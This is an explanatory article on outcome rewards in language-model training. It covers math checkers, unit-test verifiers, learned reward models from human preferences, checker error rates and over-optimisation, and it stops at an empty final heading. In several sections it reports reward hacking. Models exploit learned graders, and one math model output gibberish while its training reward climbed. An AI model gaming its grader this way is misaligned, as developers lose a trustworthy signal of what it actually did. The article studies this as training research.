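# Outcome-based rewards in language model training and how far their effects generalise

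## What an outcome reward is

An outcome reward is a score that a grader gives to a language model's finished answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. The grader may be a short program that awards 1 for a correct math result and 0 for a wrong one, or a second model that rates how well a summary reads. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system produces attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This method was part of ChatGPT's training, and it is central to the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, which write out long workings before they answer.

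A single number carries very little information about an answer that may run to thousands of words, but training on it changes more than how often a model is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely on whether its final answers were right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model began to write longer answers, go back over its own working and mix English with Chinese, though the score did not depend on any of these. What does a model learn from a score on finished answers, and where else does that learning affect its behaviour?

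### From predicting text to earning a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced "George W. Bush" and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, replied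 with two sentences about Bush and his dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, teaches a model the question-and-answer format. Developers collect prompts (the text that goes into the model) with good answers, and train the model to imitate those answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on far fewer and more carefully chosen texts. Lambert puts the number of examples at about ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024.

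Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself produces. At each position in an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, called sampled answers. A grader gives each one a reward, which is a single number, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model.

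Models don't always go through these stages in strict order. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes SFT as overlapping with a "mid-training" stage on text that already contains worked reasoning, and considers it unclear whether any base model still exists that wasn't trained on such text. The balance of compute between stages has also changed. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many as pre-training for the October 2026 model Beam.

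In a before-and-after comparison, "base model" means the model as it stood before the training under discussion, which may already have had a good deal of other training. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used purely pre-trained models as the starting point for its math comparisons but fine-tuned ones for coding and visual tasks.

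### One question, one training step

Suppose the software samples sixteen answers to a question that Lambert uses, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 77. Nine answers list the primes, add them up and finish with 77 in a marked box. Three leave out 2 and reach 75. Three count 1 as a prime and reach 78. One counts 9 as a prime, leaves out 2 and 7, and reaches 77 by luck.

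A program pulls the number out of each box and compares it with 77. The nine sound answers and the lucky one each earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The training algorithm then makes the first ten more likely and the other six less likely, by amounts that depend on how each score compares with the others.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. The reward had two components, one for correctness and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

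In SFT, someone writes out a solution to the prime question, and training pushes the model towards that text. It doesn't encourage an equally correct answer that pairs 3 with 17 and 7 with 13 to get round numbers. Training also includes no wrong answers for the model to move away from. Under an outcome reward, the pairing method earns a reward of 1 whenever the model tries it, and nobody has to write a solution. However, the reward lacks the information a written solution gives about why the answer is right.

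In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version was trained to imitate the written solutions that come with the problems. The other was given five worked examples in its prompt, generated its own solutions and was trained on those that reached the right final answer, over several rounds. Both then answered test questions by majority vote over 96 samples. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time after imitation and 23.5% after training on the model's own correct-answer solutions.

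The written steps differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 11.4% after imitation and 19.8% after training on results. These figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed, but the rate is higher after training on results under either way of counting: 7.9% against 4.8% if both annotators must have seen the fault, and 31.7% against 18.0% if one is enough.

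### When the score comes, and who gives it

The timing of a reward and the kind of grader that produces it are separate facts that are easy to confuse.

An outcome reward differs in timing from a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. If an answer lists 1 among the primes, a process grader would mark that line as wrong, while an outcome reward of 0 shows only that there is an error somewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward for a prompt x and an answer y as a single value R(x, y), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The process reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of T steps.

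The grader may be a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a reference answer, a test or a rule, and it provides the score in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

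RLHF and RLVR both normally use outcome rewards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the environment presents one customer prompt, takes one response, returns one score from the reward model and ends the episode. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which coined the term RLVR, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for the finished R1 model, with rule-based scores for math, code and logic and reward models for general requests. Its safety reward model assessed the written reasoning along with the final reply, but still returned a single score for the whole.

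Scores for individual steps can also come from either kind of grader. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps in model-written math solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict whether each step was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation in a program against the input and output types that the operation declares, without using a trained judge.

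| | One score for the finished answer | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| **A program checks** | RLVR as in Tülu 3: does the final number match? | Type checks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* |
| **A trained model judges** | RLHF as in InstructGPT | The step grader of Lightman and colleagues |

An experiment by Lightman and colleagues shows why the columns and rows should be kept separate. They trained small graders on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. For one group of graders, a large model labelled every step. For another, it gave a single verdict on each solution. A third group learned from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best, but the large model's whole-solution verdicts also beat the final-answer check, because the large model could catch solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning. Both are outcome labels, so this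 second improvement came from using a better grader to produce the labels, with no change in timing. The experiment tested how well the small graders picked out good solutions from a set, and did not use those graders to train the model that wrote the solutions.

RLVR can use step-level rewards as well as outcome rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares final-answer, step-level and mixed rewards, and observes that recent RLVR studies almost exclusively reward the final answer. Some outcome rewards require neither a single correct answer nor a model of human preference. For open-ended tasks, some developers have a model grade the response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, the scores for each criterion are then combined into one number.

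Terminology varies across the literature. Uesato and colleagues note that "verifier" is another name for a trained reward model. An "outcome reward model" is usually a trained model that predicts whether an answer will be correct, often with a separate prediction at every token. However, Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that authors have used the term in several ways. Checking whether the answer is 77 gives an outcome reward without using an outcome reward model.

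### Four things "generalise" can mean

Training generalises when its effects extend beyond the training examples. In the mildest case, they extend only to new problems of the same kind. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with RLVR on a mixture that included GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, and the model's score on the separate test questions rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%, which left little room for improvement.

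A method that solves three-step problems may fail on fifteen-step ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests for this with problems of 15 to 20 operations, beyond the range in training.

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks unlike those in training, and it may be positive or negative. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3 covered math and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format. During this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.7% to 68.2%, while its average across all the tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. These changes amount to almost no transfer in either direction. Lambert and colleagues also found in trial runs that a better score on the trained task did not guarantee a better average.

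The widest sense concerns behaviour that nobody scored. Examples include R1-Zero's longer answers and mixing of languages, and the fall in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's average on safety tests from 87.2% to 85.5% over the same RLVR stage. Developers can later start scoring such behaviour. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for staying in one language to reduce the mixing, and accepted slightly worse performance.

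Papers often use "out of distribution" for several kinds of test. Uesato and colleagues used pre-algebra questions from a different collection, which were still school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used recent exams that included physics and chemistry, and tested a grader's ability to choose among solutions. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the other, and neither is evidence about behaviour that isn't scored.

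### Counting attempts

Results also depend on how many tries a model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses an example with 200 sampled answers to one problem, of which 50 are correct:

- One answer picked at random is correct with probability 50/200, so pass@1 is 0.25.
- Ten answers picked at random include at least one correct one about 95% of the time, so pass@10 is about 0.95.

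The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With n samples of which c are correct, it is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws that contain no correct answer. Substituting the measured pass@1 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler but consistently gives too low an estimate, though the gap is small in the example (0.944 instead of 0.948).

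Pass@1 measures how reliably a model answers correctly. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts. Training can raise one while lowering the other. In mathematics, a model can also get credit for lucky guesses when k is large, like the 77 that came from counting 9 as a prime. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound throughout.

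## How math answers and summaries are scored

To score a math answer, a program finds the final answer in the model's text, such as a boxed 77, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference. Matching is easy for a small whole number and harder for a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. A summary doesn't have to match a reference, so a reward model usually scores it.

### Matching a math answer

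NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a technical guide for developers who build graders, breaks the job into four steps:

1. Extract the final answer. Prompts usually ask the model to put it in a box, which is a typesetting command such as `\boxed{77}`. The program takes the last box in the text, because earlier ones may hold intermediate results.
2. Normalise the answer and the reference, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or the symbols that mark the start and end of a formula.
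3. Test whether the two are equivalent. Identical strings pass at once. Otherwise the program can compare them as numbers within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to establish that x(x + 1) and x² + x are the same expression.
4. Return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

Code that extracts a boxed answer has to account for nested braces. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns only `\frac{1`, which doesn't match the correct answer.

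A false negative is a correct answer that scores 0. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from each of the first three steps. The checker for the company's public ranking of open models looked for one fixed closing sentence, so it extracted nothing from a solution that ended with a boxed 5 in different wording. It also could not read some intervals, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face replaced the checker and re-scored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. These scores were used for evaluation, but a checker with the same faults would produce wrong rewards in training.

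Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle. The reference answer is π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule-based checker marked it wrong.

A false positive is a wrong answer that scores 1. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found false positives in a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, a tolerance that can suit a measured length but is wrong for a count. When the reference was below 10,000, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one. From 10,000 upwards, it accepted every such answer it could judge, including 10,001 for 10,000. The sample code in NVIDIA's guide uses a tolerance a hundred times tighter, so the same problem starts at answers of about a million.

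The 77 that a model reached by counting 9 as a prime is a less clear case. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that accepting it is a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, not just the final answer.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four math datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. At least about 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On the hardest of the four datasets, the three checkers rejected between 12% and 22% of the correct answers.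 On a broader collection that includes physics and finance, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

In a narrower audit, Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so that any rejection was an error, and ran them through four checkers. Depending on the checker, between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers were accepted. Two of the four checkers were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the answers. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. These rates don't show how often checkers err in training, because models don't produce every rewriting equally often.

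Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong were in fact correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference was "any odd number of participants".

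The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while the 7% to 14% from Huang and colleagues is a share of the correct ones. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of those correct answers. It then rejects 28 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 8 are right, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistakes grows as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same.

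### What the errors do to training

Two error rates determine how much information is left in the reward. Let f₋ be the share of correct answers that score 0, and f₊ the share of wrong answers that score 1. A correct answer then earns 1 − f₋ on average, and a wrong one earns f₊. The gap between them is

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋.

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard math test and accepted no wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 0.9, so the reward separates right from wrong almost as well as a perfect checker would. If errors are random, training should still favour correct answers whenever J is above zero, but progress will be slower than with a perfect checker. At zero the reward contains no information about correctness, and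 below zero it favours wrong answers.

Experiments partly support this. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the math test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The formula describes the signal, but a particular model may still fail to learn from it. It is also hard to know how typical Qwen is, because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

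Real checkers make systematic errors, such as rejecting the same notation every time, and a model can learn to avoid that notation. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, trained a model with a checker that rejected answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese. A reward meant for mathematics had also changed the model's choice of language. False positives that a model can learn to trigger are more harmful and can halt or reverse its progress.

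Repeated false negatives also waste questions. The training algorithm compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers score 0. Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. At one point early in training, the checker found no correct answer for half of the questions, while their language-model annotators found none for only 35%. For the other 15%, the checker had rejected correct answers that the model could have learned from. Huang and colleagues recovered some of this loss by having a small language model re-examine whatever the rules rejected. Their Qwen2.5-7B model then averaged 57.3% across six math tests, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone.

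No checker can make up for a wrong reference. It will reject the right answer and reward anyone who repeats the error.

### Running code against tests

For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests. Each test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one, and the reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test. Correct programs can pass even when they are written very differently, which avoids most problems with notation. But the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs.

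Suppose the task is to add up the primes below n, and the tests use n = 3, 6 and 8. The right outputs are 2, 10 and 17. A program that adds 2 and every odd number from 3 upwards produces these outputs and earns a reward of 1. It fails once n reaches 10, because it then includes 9, and for n = 20 it returns 101 instead of 77.

MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that developers use for training, has an average of 3.1 tests per exercise, and a later extension supplies about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two sets of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of these exercises. The original tests supplied the reward for one set, the additional tests supplied it for the other, and everything else was the same. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on exercises kept out of training, the two sets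 finished only 0.20 points apart.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward and then failed the additional tests. About 48% were confirmed as real bugs. In many of the others, the tests were wrong, so adding more tests does not make scoring fully reliable. The bad rewards did little damage because the wrong programs already appeared in samples from the untrained model, and their share did not grow during the 400 training steps. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the model already made without teaching it new ones. This result comes from small models and short runs, and Zhang does not extend it to larger models.

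Gaps in the tests are easier to find on bigger programming tasks. In an audit by Rajan that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program that searched repeatedly for weaknesses got a known-wrong fix past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Having a language model write better tests is not a simple fix, because 61.9% of such tests in the same audit were defective and rejected the reference solution.

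### From word overlap to human comparisons

The methods used to check math answers don't work for summaries, because a summary can be good in too many ways. Researchers first tried comparing each summary to a reference without requiring an exact match. ROUGE, a family of measures that predates modern language models, measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

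If the reference summary is "The council approved the budget", the false summary "The council rejected the budget" shares four of its five words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8. "Councillors passed the spending plan" is accurate but scores only 0.2, because it shares just one word with the reference.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to summarize news articles using reinforcement learning with ROUGE as a reward. People then rated summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written each one. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the models compared, but raters found its summaries the least readable. Many ended in short, cut-off sentences. A model trained on both the ROUGE reward and imitation of human summaries received the highest ratings for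 readability and relevance.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave up word overlap and trained on people's choices. Their process had three steps, which they could repeat:

1. Collect several summaries of the same Reddit post, from different versions of the model and from the original author, and ask a person to choose the better one of a pair.
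2. Train a reward model on these choices. It takes a post and one summary as input, and its output is a single number.
3. Use that number as the reward in reinforcement learning.

People choose between two summaries without scoring either. The scores come from a model fitted to their choices.

### Turning choices into scores

If the reward model gives summary a the score r_a and summary b the score r_b, the predicted probability that a person will prefer a is

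P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

The sigmoid function turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the summary the person picked. If the person picks a, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks b, to which the model gave 27%, the penalty is about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, which tends to raise the score of the chosen summary and lower the score of the other. Over many thousands of choices, the scores settle at values that make the predicted probabilities fit the choices as closely as possible.

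Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.2 by itself does not mean a summary is good. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one summary over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers a summary because it corrects one small spelling mistake, the formula requires a large difference in score.

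The method worked well on the task it was built for. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training, and people rated the summaries nearly as highly as the human-written references. The training transferred to a different kind of text, but the task was still to write a short summary that people like, so the result provides no evidence about math or code.

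### Approval is not a fact check

A reader who hasn't looked closely at the article has no reason to prefer "The council approved the budget" to "The council rejected the budget", since both are short, clear and grammatical. If the people comparing summaries miss the error, the reward model learns that the false version is just as good. If they catch it, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to summaries that contradict the article, which it receives as input. But the formula doesn't require the reward model to check the summary against the article. It is trained to predict approval, so any feature of a summary that goes with approval can raise the score.

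Fluency is one such feature, and it is much easier to detect than a reversed verb. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that reward scores can change substantially after small changes to the wording. A math checker, by contrast, rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation, but fluent writing cannot make it accept 75 when the answer is 77.

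### Pushing the learned score too far

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of existing summaries. As reinforcement learning changes the summarising model, the reward model has to score summaries less and less like the ones it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the summarising model's output probabilities move away from what they were before reinforcement learning.

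They then varied the strength of the penalty. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation, but with further optimisation their ratings fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

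R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the gold score rises to about 1.36 when d is 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4 it is back at zero, where it started. Larger reward models generally gave a higher peak. The gold score was itself a model's output, however, so the curve describes how two models come apart and stands in for human judgment only as far as the gold model does.

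More recent work finds the same pattern with other learned graders, though it does not test this formula. In 2025 Huang and colleagues trained a math model with a checker that combined rules and a small language model, and had GPT-4o grade the same answers separately. The two scores stayed close for about 450 training steps. Then the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and the math model had begun submitting single symbols or long strings of gibberish as answers. When they trained with the rule-based checker alone, the two scores did not diverge.

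## Why outcome rewards became the main training signal

In the first careful comparisons, in 2022 and 2023, scoring a model's reasoning steps worked better than scoring only its final answers, at least for producing sound reasoning. By 2025, developers of reasoning models were mostly rewarding final answers anyway, largely for practical reasons. Final-answer labels cost little, a program can check millions of answers, and a fixed rule is harder to fool than a learned score. Developers also hoped that a model trained without human demonstrations would find methods of its own. The evidence only partly supports each of these reasons.

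### The early case for scoring steps

In the DeepMind experiment by Uesato and colleagues, training on correct final answers produced about as many right answers as imitating written solutions, but more faulty steps. In one word problem, a character goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get 12. That answer is correct, so an outcome reward does nothing to discourage the false statement.

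Those first results came from majority votes. Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders to pick the best of the 96 sampled solutions. One learned only from final answers and predicted after every step whether the solution would end correctly. The other learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. In some runs, the graders also chose solutions or steps for the model to imitate, for up to five rounds. In all the results below, a grader picked the final solution.

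| Training method | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that reached the right answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions ranked highest by the outcome-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then own solutions ranked highest by the outcome-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then own steps ranked highest by the step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

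The annotators disagreed too often for the small differences in the last column to mean much. The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is more interesting, because neither method used step labels, and the only written solutions they used were five examples in the prompt. Although the outcome-trained grader had learned only from final answers, its predictions matched people's step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where bad steps more often lead to good results.

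At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and built their main graders from GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid labelling obvious errors, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current grader. For comparison, they trained another grader on automatic final-answer checks of 100 solutions per problem, a training set about ten times larger than the human-labelled one.

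Each grader then chose one solution from a large pool for each of 500 test problems. The step-trained grader's choices were correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome-trained grader did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step-trained grader as the pool grew. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step-trained grader got 72.9% right, the outcome-trained grader got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

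Lightman and colleagues also ran the controlled comparison with small graders because the two training sets differed in more than their labels. Neither experiment tested how reliable a grader trained on step-level labels remains when a model is trained for thousands of updates to raise the score the grader gives it.

### Cheap labels, expensive answers

Uesato and colleagues report that a final-answer label takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. Datasets such as MATH already include reference answers. Developers can also reuse each label many times, since the model writes new answers on each pass. In trial runs for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues went through the 7,473 GSM8K training questions about 13 times. The full RLVR mixture had roughly 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and instructions with checkable constraints.

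People can't label reasoning steps fast enough for training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which used 512 answers per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. After about 147 training steps, it had used more answers than the 75,000 solutions in OpenAI's step-labelled dataset. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale, and tries to make a grader better at checking steps by rewarding only its verdicts on whole solutions.

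Much of the money saved on labels is spent on computation, because the model has to write all those answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Building a checker can also take work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose original tests were not public, and had an older model write programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the remaining tests that caught known wrong submissions.

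Some automatic checks are also slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally post-trained model with the same base. The gap was far wider on the AIME math problems, where R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. NVIDIA later gave software tasks a separate reinforcement learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) because attempts at them take much longer to generate than those at other tasks.

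The need for an automatic check also affects which tasks a model practises. DeepSeek's reasoning prompts included 26,000 math questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and a set of programming tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine, so a model trained this way gets far more practice at finding answers than at proving theorems.

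### Is a rule harder to fool?

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score either outcomes or steps in R1's reasoning tasks. It had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs, and retraining the graders would take more computation and complicate training.

DeepSeek had tried process rewards early on and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned step grader brings back reward hacking. DeepSeek accepted that step graders are good at choosing among finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had measured, but judged the benefit in reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It presented this as its own failed attempt and cautioned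 that the method might still work for others.

DeepSeek published evidence of reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model. As training went on, the reward rose while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tested adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward. The correctness reward worked better alone, and the combination made average results across their tests noisier.

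Later papers make a similar case against learned step graders. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that they are as easy to game as the learned outcome scores that RLVR replaced. *VeriGate* (2026) grants that step graders help a model learn which steps deserve credit, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws.

In contrast, Uesato and colleagues found that training with a learned grader produced fewer wrong answers and fewer faulty steps than training on the final-answer check. The length of training may explain the difference. Their model had at most five rounds to exploit the grader, and the researchers retrained the grader after every round in the runs without imitation, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Both results would fit a learned score that helps at first and misleads later, as in the over-optimisation experiments on summaries.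 But the two projects also used different models, data and algorithms, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Models can over-optimise for rules as well. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in their RLVR runs, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all tests usually fell. They also found over-optimisation on instructions with checkable constraints, where a program can confirm, for example, that an answer has exactly three paragraphs but not that they are worth reading.

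### Methods nobody demonstrated

DeepSeek also argued that imitation limits a model to the quality of its examples. Written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them, so a model that copies them may never learn to check its own work. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning in R1-Zero for this reason.

The model's behaviour during training gives this some support. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong" in R1-Zero's answers and found they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not fine-tuned the model on examples of this behaviour.

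The model may still have seen such examples in pre-training. The base model's data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that if the correct answer is already among the base model's 15 most likely guesses, reinforcement learning may only move it to the top.

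DeepSeek addressed the first concern by training Qwen2-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Copied reasoning from OpenAI's reasoning models can't account for that gain, because Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before the first of them. Kambhampati's explanation could still account for it, because a model may have correct answers among its likely guesses without having seen another model's reasoning.

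Imitation can also work better than reinforcement learning when the examples are good enough. DeepSeek trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that copy scored 47.0% on AIME. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its R1 models, scored 72.6%. Imitation was the better choice for a developer with a small model and access to a stronger one. But the stronger model had learned much of its reasoning from outcome rewards, so imitation still depended on that earlier training.

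### From a final polish to most of the computation

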